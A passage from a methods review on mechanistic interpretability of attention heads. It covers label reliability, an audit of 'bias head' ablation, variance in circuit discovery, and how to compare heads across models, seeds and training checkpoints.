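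The agreement of 77 to 87 percent is also partly due to chance, because a few labels cover most heads. In the largest model, 67 percent of heads had the first-token label and 27 percent the diffuse label. Two random labellings with the same proportions would agree on about 52 percent of heads. Only 2 to 6 percent of heads in each model had the "induction" label, so overall agreement would hardly change even if that label were completely unstable. Agreement should therefore be reported separately for each label.

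Halving or doubling the cutoffs also changed 7 to 35 percent of the labels. Some broader findings depended less on the cutoffs. For example, Makou and colleagues found that first-token heads were underrepresented in the shared part of the circuits at every cutoff they tried.

### A ranking that was stable from six prompts

A small sample is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues ranked the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B by their importance for retrieving hidden information from a long text. The ranking from six samples had a rank correlation of 0.921 with the ranking from 32, and adding samples beyond 12 barely changed the ranking. If the six samples were among the 32, the overlap alone would produce some correlation, but only about 0.4 if the scores were pure noise.

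The stability comes partly from how few heads score near the cutoff of 0.01. Averaged over several text lengths, 29 heads scored above the cutoff, 407 scored below 0.005, and only 12 fell in between, so moderate errors change few labels. The ranking also predicted which heads the model depends on. Removing the top few caused retrieval to collapse, while removing the same number of random heads had far less effect.

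Six samples were enough to identify the heads for one role, which had a few strong heads and was measured on prompts built to isolate it. This doesn't show that six samples are enough to label a head selective or entangled, which also requires scores on other roles and a test of the differences. The heads selected also depended on the type of prompt. Prompts that hid numbers selected similar heads, while prompts that hid long random identifiers selected a different set. Adding more number prompts would not have revealed the heads found only with identifier prompts.

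### A procedure that allows for "undetermined"

The following steps guard against these errors.

1. Choose the roles, the smallest damage that matters, and the margin required for selectivity before scoring any heads. For each role, write null prompts that match the test prompts in format and length but don't involve the role. Subtract each head's null score from its score on the role.
2. Divide the templates, along with the names or numbers that fill them, into a selection group and an evaluation group.
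3. Rank the heads on the selection group. Fix a shortlist and the top role of each head on it.
4. Test the shortlist on the evaluation group with false-discovery control. A shortlist of 20 heads and six roles requires 120 tests instead of 6,144, so real effects pass more easily.
5. Compute intervals for each head's damage on every role and for the lead of its top role over each other role. Use paired differences where possible, and resample templates before prompts.
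6. Run the whole procedure on two halves of the null prompts. It should produce almost no labels.

The label then depends on where the intervals lie, counting only roles that passed in step 4.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Selective | Damage on the top role is clearly above the minimum, and its lead over every other role is clearly above the margin |
| Entangled | Damage on two or more roles is clearly above the minimum, and the top role's lead over the second is clearly below the margin |
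| No tested role | Damage on every role is clearly below the minimum |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

"Clearly" means the whole interval is on that side of the line. Heads A, B and C from the earlier example illustrate this, with a minimum of 0.10 nats and a margin of 0.50. The heads and their intervals are invented.

| Head | Damage on top role | Damage on second role | Lead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
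| A | 0.90 (0.75 to 1.05) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.02) | selective |
| B | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.47) | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.20) | entangled |
| C | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) | no tested role |
| B, with a ninth as many independent prompts | 0.40 (0.04 to 0.76) | 0.35 (−0.01 to 0.71) | 0.05 (−0.40 to 0.50) | undetermined |

The last row has the same averages as the second, but its intervals are three times as wide. A rule based only on the averages would label the head entangled in both cases. "Undetermined" describes the evidence, not the head, so more prompts from new templates may settle the label. Researchers who report what share of heads are selective should also report what share are undetermined. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low count of entangled heads is due to the model or the size of the prompt set.

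## When wording or a confound drives the score

Testing a head on more prompts of the same kind reduces chance error, but any error that all the prompts share remains. Suppose every prompt about adding clock times is a question and every comparison prompt is a statement. A head that responds to question marks will score high for adding, and a thousand more prompts won't change that. The average score is

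$$\bar{s} = \text{role effect} + \text{wording effect} + \text{sampling error}$$

and only the last term shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

Psychologists call a test reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is named for. Researchers can check a score's reliability by splitting the examples in half at random, scoring every head on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full set is about $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 0.90 between halves gives 0.95. The question-mark head would easily pass this check, because it doesn't test validity.

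### An audit of "bias heads"

Several groups have tried to find the attention heads responsible for social bias and switch them off. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits one such method, DiffHeads (Han et al., 2026). DiffHeads gives a model questions that invite a stereotype. The model answers either directly or after reasoning step by step, and a judge labels each answer fair or unfair. The method then scores each head separately on the unfair and fair answers, and removes the heads that rank high only on the unfair ones.

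Alam reproduced this in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 60 questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" The prompts also gave the model a persona that encouraged it to choose. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group, and fair if it declined or hedged. The score for head $h$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big[(W_O z_{h,r})\cdot \bar{v}\,\big]_+^2$$

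where $R$ is the set of answer tokens, $W_O z_{h,r}$ is what the head writes at token $r$, and $\bar{v}$ is a reference direction computed from the start of the answer. The bracket with a plus sign turns negative values into zero. The score is partly circular, as Alam points out, because each head helps to write the direction that it is then compared with. Taking the top 20 heads on unfair answers, and dropping those also in the top 20 on fair answers, left ten "bias heads" in each model.

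A map of the model lists the difference between each head's two scores. The maps had a split-half reliability of 0.950 in Qwen and 0.959 in Llama. When Alam shuffled the fairness labels, reliability fell to about zero, so the maps reflected some real difference between the two groups of answers.

Unfair answers were shorter than fair ones because choosing a group takes fewer words than declining to. In Qwen, unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and fair ones 105. Alam therefore built a second map from the same scores, comparing long answers with short ones regardless of fairness. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, negative because the unfair answers were the short ones. Four further checks also pointed to length. But in all of the data, short answers were mostly unfair and long ones mostly fair, so the evidence couldn't show whether the heads responded to length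 or fairness.

### Four prompt styles

To separate length from fairness, Alam added two instructions, asking for a choice followed by a detailed explanation to produce long unfair answers, and for one short sentence to produce short fair ones. With the original two styles, this gave 240 answers, which implies that only one of the models was used. The ten heads stayed the same.

Across all the answers, the heads' score still fell with length, with a correlation of −0.758. Within each style, the picture was different.

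| Prompt style | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Choice with detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

In the short-sentence style, length explained 1 percent of the variance in the score. This alone is weak evidence against a length effect, because those answers averaged only ten tokens, and a narrow range of lengths lowers any correlation with length. The differences between styles are stronger evidence. After adjusting for other factors, the score was high for the short sentences and for step-by-step answers of about 384 tokens, but low for detailed answers of about 165. If the head responded to length, the detailed answers would have scored in the middle.

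Prompt style alone explained 64 percent of the variance, compared with 52 percent for length and the fairness label together. Alam predicted that the heads would follow length and reports that the prediction failed. It is unclear which aspect of the style matters, because the wording, the position of the instruction and the format of the answer changed together.

### Fairness or the mention of a group

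The score followed the fairness label in every style. In the short-sentence style, the label was almost the same variable as whether the answer named a group, so the result there is weak support for the name "bias heads".

| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

Whether an answer names a group has a correlation of 0.95 with whether it is labelled unfair. The zero follows from the labelling rule, which calls an answer unfair only if it finds a group's name. The 12 reflects the model's short refusals, such as saying that a trait is "not determined by gender". A head that responds to words like "men" would therefore get nearly the same scores as one that responds to unfairness. Together with length, naming a group explained 53 percent of the variance in this style, and the fairness label explained 55 percent.

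More questions of the same kind would mostly increase the counts of 47 and 12, so the researcher has to change how the model answers. If the groups were options A and B, for example, the model could choose one without naming it, and an instruction could make it name both when it refuses. Alam suggests comparing the probabilities of fixed candidate answers, among other remedies.

### What happened when Alam removed the heads

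Alam switched off the ten heads while each model answered 80 new questions. Han and colleagues' description of the reference direction can be read two ways, and the two readings selected mostly different heads in Qwen, so Alam tested both. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76 percent to 78 percent with one set and 87 percent with the other. In Llama, one set raised the share from 71 to 80 percent. The other appeared to lower it to 58 percent, but Alam excluded that run because 25 of the 80 answers could not be classified. No usable run made the answers fairer. In a separate test, removing the persona from Qwen's prompt lowered the share of unfair answers from 97 to 18 percent.

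Alam also drew ten random sets per model, replacing each selected head with another from the same layer. Among the sets that didn't break the model's output, the unfair share ranged from 64 to 100 percent in Qwen and from 60 to 89 percent in Llama. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that removing random heads either reduces bias or greatly increases it.

As a positive control, Alam removed the heads that ranked high only on fair answers. This turned eight fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and none changed the other way. The procedure can detect an effect with 80 questions, so its failure to find any debiasing is more informative. But the control doesn't show that these heads have a special role in fairness. In Qwen, the resulting unfair share was well within the random range, and removing one set of "bias heads" also turned eight fair answers unfair.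 Alam suggests that both lists may contain heads the model needs for refusing.

The audit was much smaller than the original study, which used 2,516 questions to find the heads. Alam ran both models with weights rounded to 4 bits, which may affect head scores. Alam also replaced the language-model judge with a rule that agreed with one human annotator on 87 percent of 120 answers. These changes may have removed some of the original effect. The results undermine this way of identifying bias heads, but the models may still have such heads.

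### Three kinds of variance

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026; not the Wu of the retrieval-head study) study a related problem in circuits, scoring the connections between components rather than whole heads. They distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is the change when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is the change from prompt to prompt in how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

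Wu and colleagues reduced resampling variance with a better estimate of importance. The usual method moves the input from an altered prompt to the original in small steps. It averages the output's sensitivity to a connection over those steps, then multiplies the average by the total change in the connection's activation. Their method multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds the products. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in a step where the sensitivity is 1, then by 0.1 in a step where it is 0. The output changes by 0.9, which is what their method gives, while the usual method gives 0.5.

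They consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. The usual measure of a circuit's error is

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how far the preference for the right answer moves between the altered prompt and the original. If the model's preference moves by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60, the error is 0.25. If they move by 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but the error is 20. Head scores expressed as a share of a small effect can go wrong in the same way.

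Rephrasing variance was harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template. They overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Circuits also differed by template in Pythia 160M and on other tasks. Since a task can have any number of templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

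But some of these templates differ in more than wording. After "The teachers from the village", the verb has to agree with the first noun, but after "The teachers said the author", with the second. The model must find the relevant noun in a different place, so we should expect some difference between the circuits.

### Changing only the names

Names are a cleaner test, because replacing John and Mary with Bob and Alice leaves the indirect-object task the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the names and found different circuits in GPT-2. The circuits overlapped less as they kept more connections. Their gradient-based method always returns the same circuit for the same prompts, so the differences did not come from randomness in the method. They argue that a single mechanism should not depend on the names.

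Still, changing the names also changes the sample of prompts. To attribute the difference in circuits to the names, a researcher would need to know how much circuits differ between batches that use the same names.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) varied name order and wording independently, combining two name orders with 15 wordings of the same task. Their method traces what causes each head to attend where it does on a single prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped cleanly by whether the indirect object came first or second, and wording had no clear effect. In Pythia 160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

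Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, works in both name orders but receives very different signals about where to attend. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model seems to rely on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. "Name mover" describes what the head does in both orders, but how it finds the name would need a separate explanation for each.

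### The case for a shared core

Different circuits may share their most important parts. The shared connections that Makou and colleagues found recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but their smallest model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for concepts such as toxicity. The components involved varied across 100 prompts, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

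In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task, such as "cities" on a prompt about capitals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 percent of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. The criterion was loose, since a head needed only one matching word among its top ten on a tenth of the prompts.

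But Yang and colleagues also patched the heads' average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:", and outputs from both prompt styles raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task did not have the same effect. In earlier work they cite, however, instructions and examples relied on mostly different function-vector heads. Whether a label still applies when the wording changes therefore depends on the head's role.

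*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version with different syntax, complexity or subject matter. After allowing for noise in the scores, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. The median overlap between the two circuits was 0.54 for pairs with transfer both ways and 0.55 for pairs with transfer one way, so overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing.

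Pooling the versions can also hide a real difference. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, and found a single circuit that worked well for both, even though a circuit found on either task alone failed on the other.

Pooling also affected the results of Chen and colleagues, who found a core of connections that looked indispensable only when one circuit had to handle both name orders. They searched 20 times for indirect-object circuits, penalising overlap with earlier ones, and 11 connections still appeared in every circuit. On their own, these 11 solved the task more than 90 percent of the time. Forbidding three important connections lowered average accuracy to 52 percent, about chance. When they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, however, they found accurate circuits for each without those three connections.

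### Crossing roles with wordings

A crossed design tests every role in every wording. Suppose a researcher tests adding clock times only in full sentences and subtracting them only in equations. Removing any one of three hypothetical heads causes 0.60 nats of damage on adding and 0.10 on subtracting, so all three look like adding heads. Testing addition in equations and subtraction in full sentences as well distinguishes them.

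| Head | Adding, sentence | Adding, equation | Subtracting, sentence | Subtracting, equation | What the head responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | sentences |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | adding |
| G | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | adding in sentences |

The role effect is the average damage on adding minus the average damage on subtracting, with each wording weighted equally. It is 0 for head E, 0.50 for F and 0.25 for G. The role effect alone makes G look like a weaker version of F, so the researcher should also report the difference within each wording. For G, the difference is 0.50 in sentences and 0 in equations, so G's label should mention sentences.

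Testing a head on two wordings can expose a confound, but it can't show that the head's label holds for wordings in general. That requires testing many templates that all keep the computation the same. Some of the templates for verb agreement change it.

If the researcher suspects a particular confound, such as length or a repeated word, the prompts should include the combinations that are normally rare. For example, Quirke used prompts with the same answer but different computations, and found that the strongest patterns in a head's output sometimes followed the surface form. If the role's definition rules out one of the combinations, as Alam's labelling rule did, the researcher has to change the definition or drop the more specific label.

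The last comparison is with other heads in the same layer, which read from the same residual stream and whose outputs pass through the same later layers. The researcher should calculate the role effect for these heads too, because many heads in a layer may do more damage on adding than on subtracting. With $m$ random comparisons, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/(m+1)$. The nine usable random sets in Qwen couldn't give a p-value below 0.10, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. A single head in GPT-2 small has only 11 others in its layer, so even the most extreme head can't get below 0.083.

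## Comparing heads between models

If two models are trained from different random starts, "layer 5, head 2" in one needn't do the same job as "layer 5, head 2" in the other. Each layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their matrices, leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have about 479 million possible orders, and training doesn't favour any of them.

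Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Heads can then be reordered only within their group, or as whole groups, but their numbering is still arbitrary. Layer numbers aren't arbitrary, because layers run in a fixed order, but layer 5 is near the middle of a 12-layer model and near the start of a 32-layer one.

Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, measured how little the numbers carry over. They compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had described a restaurant and wrongly claimed that it kept the same hours from Monday to Sunday. For the word "Sunday", the researchers calculated a ratio for every head:

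$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{A}_{\text{response}}}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}}$ is the head's average attention to a token of the prompt, and $\bar{A}_{\text{response}}$ is its average attention to a token that the model had already written. The correlation between the two models' 1,024 ratios was 0.04, whereas it would be high if heads with the same number did the same thing. For example, head 13 in layer 30 had one of the highest ratios in Llama-2 and a ratio near zero in Mistral. Over 104 wrong words that both models had written, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

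If the ratio changed with depth in the same way in both models, the correlation would be positive even if the heads within each layer were in random order. Depth therefore doesn't explain much of this ratio either. The two models may still contain similar heads in different places, so researchers need another way to match them.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which heads in different models can correspond.

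| Kind | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that meet the same functional definition |
| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | The heads emerge at a similar point in training |
| Relation | The heads interact with other parts of the model in the same way |
| Configuration | The heads occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space |

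Heads in two models must at least share a function to count as "the same" head, and Trott considers this probably the only kind of similarity that is strictly necessary. The other kinds make the claim stronger and more specific. Induction heads show four of the five kinds. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training, and they depend on an earlier previous-token head.

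To try out the scheme, Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size. He scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token in ten English stories, then took each model's highest score at each of 16 points in training. This avoids the numbering problem because it doesn't matter which head the score belongs to.

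Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation. The curves of maximum score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The narrow window in which the rise began, between about 512 and 2,000 steps, is better evidence of consistent timing than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

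Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, their relative depth was only weakly consistent, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott divided a head's previous-token attention by its attention to the current token, but the timing results did not.

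Larger models had an earlier onset and a higher peak. Part of the difference in peaks may come from the number of heads, which ranges from 24 in the smallest model to 384 in the largest. The highest of 384 scores will usually exceed the highest of 24 even if both sets come from the same distribution. The study covers only where the heads attend, so it is stronger evidence of shared behaviour than of shared function.

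### Finding each head's closest match

A maximum can show that two models both have a previous-token head, but not how many of their other heads correspond. To find that out, researchers compare heads in pairs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They ran the same prompts through two copies and compared heads by their attention matrices. These matrices are directly comparable because their rows and columns correspond to the prompt's tokens, which both copies share.

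The similarity of two heads on one prompt is the cosine of the angle between their attention matrices, with each matrix written out as one long vector. Call its average over the prompts $\bar{s}(h, h')$. The stability of head $h$ is then

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{h'}\, \bar{s}(h, h')$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, the sum runs over the other copies, and $h'$ runs over the heads of the same layer in copy $n$. A head scores 1 if every other copy has a head in that layer with an identical attention pattern.

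In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The dip was deeper in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one in the same layer, but middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

### What a similarity of 0.70 means

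A cosine of 0.70 sounds like a fairly good match, but attention weights are never negative and many heads attend mostly to the first token. Suppose two heads each put 0.6 of their attention on the first token and 0.4 on one other token, and never choose the same other token. Their cosine is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

although the part of their behaviour that a label would describe doesn't overlap at all.

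Prompt length also affects the cosine. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so its attention pattern is the same in every head. If two heads put all their attention on different tokens at every later position, their cosine is 1 divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.20 for a five-token prompt and 0.02 for a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the more varied interactions in longer prompts, but short prompts also limit how much heads can differ.

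The middle-layer heads were also the least similar to the other heads in their own layer, which affects how to read the dip. If all the heads in a layer attend similarly, any of them is a good match for any other, and the layer looks stable whether or not training reproduces its individual heads. A fairer score would subtract each head's average similarity to the heads other than its best match.

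### Weight decay and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues trained each kind of model with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds a form of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. It clearly raised head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, but made little difference in shallow models with MLP blocks. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser.

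They tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The result also fits the earlier example of two heads that share two roles, where weight decay favours keeping the roles apart. If this explains the result, heads in models trained with weight decay should be more selective, but the study didn't measure selectivity.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream's stability with centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the vectors, so its scores are not on the same scale as the heads' scores. The result is still what we would expect if training constrains the sum of the heads' outputs more than it constrains what each head contributes.

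### One-to-one matching

Two heads in one model can have the same best match in the other. In this invented example, heads A and B are in one model, and heads C and D are in the other.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Both A and B match C best, with an average similarity of 0.925, which leaves D without a partner. A one-to-one matching has to include D, and the best total comes from pairing A with D and B with C, for an average of 0.75. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching efficiently for any number of heads. Best-match scores are suitable for checking whether a kind of head exists in the other model, and one-to-one matching for checking whether the models have the same heads in the same numbers.

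Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to transfer a hallucination detector from one model to another. They paired layers by relative depth, then paired heads within those layers by how close their average attention ratios were. If one model had more heads per layer, some of its heads went unmatched. They measured how often the detector gave a hallucinated token a higher score than a correct one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing. Averaged over six models, the rate was 51.5 percent when the detector relied on the original head numbering and 57.1 percent when the heads were matched first.

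That small gain is only weak evidence that the heads don't correspond. The matching used one ratio per head, so it could easily pair heads with similar ratios but different roles. The ratio estimates for the new model also came from a single response.

Their own detector gives the same result whatever order the heads of a layer are in, so it doesn't match heads between models and can only learn patterns that don't depend on the numbering. The two versions they tested scored 67.8 and 69.4 on models left out of training, while a variant that used the head numbers scored 58.7. Attention patterns therefore carry some information about hallucination that is common to several models, though these results don't show which heads carry it.

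### Head profiles of 67 models

Comparing attention matrices across model families is harder, because the models may split the same text into different tokens. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, avoided this problem by reducing each head to one number. They multiplied the attention a head gives each token by the size of what it writes from that token, added up the results, and expressed the sum as a share of the model's total. The list of these shares is the model's head profile.

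The profile hardly depends on the text. When Maiorca and colleagues calculated it separately on two halves of their documents, the two profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. To compare profiles between models with different numbers of heads, they divided each model's heads into ten groups by relative depth and correlated the group averages.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Average rank correlation |
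|---|---|---|
| A model and a version derived from it | 17 | 0.99 |
| Same architecture, different family | 108 | 0.82 |
| Same family, different size or version | 55 | 0.78 |
| Different architecture | 2,031 | 0.37 |
| Any pair, with each model's heads shuffled | 2,211 | 0.00 |

These figures compare the depths at which models do most of their attending, not individual heads. Shuffling the heads within each layer would not change the ten averages, so the shuffled control must have moved heads between layers. Maiorca and colleagues also repeated the comparison after summing the heads in each layer, and the correlations for the four kinds of pair were the same to three decimal places. Two models could therefore have a correlation of 0.99 even if every head had a different role.

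Heads are more likely to correspond when one model is derived from the other. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so head 2 in layer 5 of a chat model began as head 2 in layer 5 of its base model. Researchers can therefore compare heads by number and test directly whether a head's role has changed.

Models are much more similar in which tokens they attend to than in where in the network they attend to them. Maiorca and colleagues added up the attention that each token receives from all heads in a model. On the same document, a model's totals had an average correlation of 0.87 with the average totals of the other 66 models. There was almost no correlation when the other models' average came from a different document.

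### The same roles with different selectivity

Researchers can avoid matching heads between models by looking in each model for heads that meet the same definition. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using short logic problems in two Qwen3 models as well as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. (This is a different Chen from the one who changed only the names in prompts.) A typical problem states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C.

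The researchers named three roles for heads based on their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses and are mostly in early layers. Transmission heads gather information within a clause and carry it to the clause's last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the question or the expression back to the words "True" and "False", mostly in middle and late layers. All four models had heads of each kind.

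Chen and colleagues then removed the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads for each role and compared the damage with the effect of removing heads without a role. In the Qwen models, removing the labelled heads did far more damage. In Qwen3-14B, with the facts stated first, removing 32 heads changed the right answer's lead in probability over the wrong one as follows:

| Heads removed | Change in the lead |
|---|---|
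| Fact-retrieval | −0.58 |
| Transmission | −0.51 |
| Splitting | −0.21 |
| Heads without a role | +0.05 |

The ranking of the roles is less certain than their contrast with the other heads. Chen and colleagues say fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads at every size, but when they removed only 8 or 16 heads from this model, removing transmission heads lowered the lead more.

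In Mistral, removing heads without a role also did severe damage, so the effect of removing labelled heads is weak evidence about the roles. In Llama, accuracy fell to about 55 percent with eight heads removed and stayed there with 64 removed, and the results did not distinguish the three roles.

The ablation results don't establish that Llama's heads are less selective than Qwen's. Llama was right only 60 percent of the time before the researchers removed any heads, and guessing would give about 50 percent, so it had too little accuracy to lose for any role to stand out. The test prompts also seem to have differed in difficulty. Llama and Mistral scored 64 and 65 percent on the full benchmark, but on the prompts for the ablation test they started at 60 and 99 percent. The study supports the claim that heads with these attention patterns occur in three model families, but not a ranking of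 the families by how selective their heads are.

### Why counts of heads are hard to compare

Many papers report how many heads of a certain kind a model has. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) counted retrieval heads in four models of similar size. In each test, the model had to find a random passphrase hidden in a long passage from a book. A head counted as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight fell on the hidden sentence in more than a tenth of the tests.

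| Model | Grouped-query attention | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | no | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | no | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

The total number of heads is the easiest difference between models to correct for. Qwen has only 12 more retrieval heads than Llama-3.1, but the share of its heads that are retrieval heads is more than 1.5 times as large. Differences in total heads also affect ablations that remove a fixed number of heads. For example, eight heads are 0.5 percent of the heads in Qwen3-14B and 0.8 percent of those in Llama-3.1-8B.

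The share of labelled heads is harder to compare between models when only some of them use grouped-query attention. Heads in a group use the same keys and values, so they are less independent than heads with their own, and four labelled heads from one group may amount to a single copying mechanism. In this sample, the shares for the two grouped-query models fall between those for the other two, so there is no sign that grouping raises or lowers the share. But with only four models, which also differ in training data, such an effect could easily be missed.

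The count also depends on the test. OLMo's count ranged from 81 to 95 as Bayram changed the passage lengths, a wider spread than the difference between the two Llama models. A second scoring method, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the hidden sentence, produced quite different lists. For Qwen, only 22 percent of the heads on either list were on both. Two lists of 59 heads with that overlap would share about 21.

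Tokenisers can change what a score measures. Llama-2 splits "Wednesday" into "Wed", "nes" and "day", while Mistral treats it as one token. At the last token of that word, a previous-token head attends to "nes" in Llama-2 and to the preceding word in Mistral. The two heads get the same label from the same text but pass on different information. A tokeniser that splits words more often also makes every prompt longer, which raises any selectivity ratio that compares attention on a target with an even spread over the prompt.

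### A fairer comparison

The comparison should start from the same text for every model. Bayram wrote each test as a passage, a passphrase and a position, without reference to tokens, and kept only the tests whose length suited all four models, so every model got the same tests. For tasks that some models often fail, researchers can also restrict the comparison to prompts that all the models answer correctly, and report how many remain. If each model is instead tested on whichever prompts it answers correctly, the weaker models get an easier set.

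Effect sizes are more informative than counts because they don't depend on a cutoff, but the unit matters when comparing models, just as it does when comparing roles. A drop of five percentage points is about half of Llama's lead over guessing on the logic problems, but only a ninth of the lead of Qwen3-8B, which started at 97 percent.

Each model also needs its own null distribution. Bayram compared the size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads, and found a similar difference in Llama-2 and OLMo, at 0.47 and 0.50 standard deviations. To check whether this was related to retrieval, he shuffled the labels among the heads of each layer 10,000 times. The difference in OLMo was far outside the shuffled range ($p = 0.0001$), but the difference in Llama-2 was well within it ($p = 0.43$). Retrieval heads in Llama-2 may be in layers where all the heads have larger query weights.

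In Qwen, the retrieval heads' query weights were 0.49 standard deviations smaller than those of the other heads, and this difference also passed the shuffling test. Yet in both Qwen and OLMo, switching off the retrieval heads ruined retrieval, while switching off random heads did not. In Trott's terms, the heads correspond in function but not in configuration, at least on this measure. A researcher who had studied only one of the two models might have thought the size of the query weights was a general property of retrieval heads.

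The last requirement is several training runs of each model. Suppose researchers train each of two architectures three times. In the first, 5, 7 and 9 percent of heads are selective, and in the second, 8, 10 and 12 percent. The averages differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. This difference is 1.8 standard errors from zero, but significance would require 2.8. With only one run of each, the researchers could have found between a 7-point lead for the second architecture and a 1-point lead for the first.

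Few public models come with several training runs. Bayram repeated his tests with three seeds, but those seeds changed the prompts, not the models' weights. The results varied little between seeds, which shows that the measurements are repeatable for these four models. They don't show whether another OLMo, trained the same way from different initial weights, would also have about twice as many retrieval heads as Llama-2.

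## Comparing heads between training checkpoints

Checkpoints are copies of one model's weights, saved at different points in a single training run. Head 2 in layer 5 at step 10,000 is therefore the same head as at step 9,000, after a thousand small updates. Training never swaps two heads' matrices, so researchers can follow a head by its number without the matching methods that separate models require. But the number only identifies a set of weights, and what those weights do can change during training.

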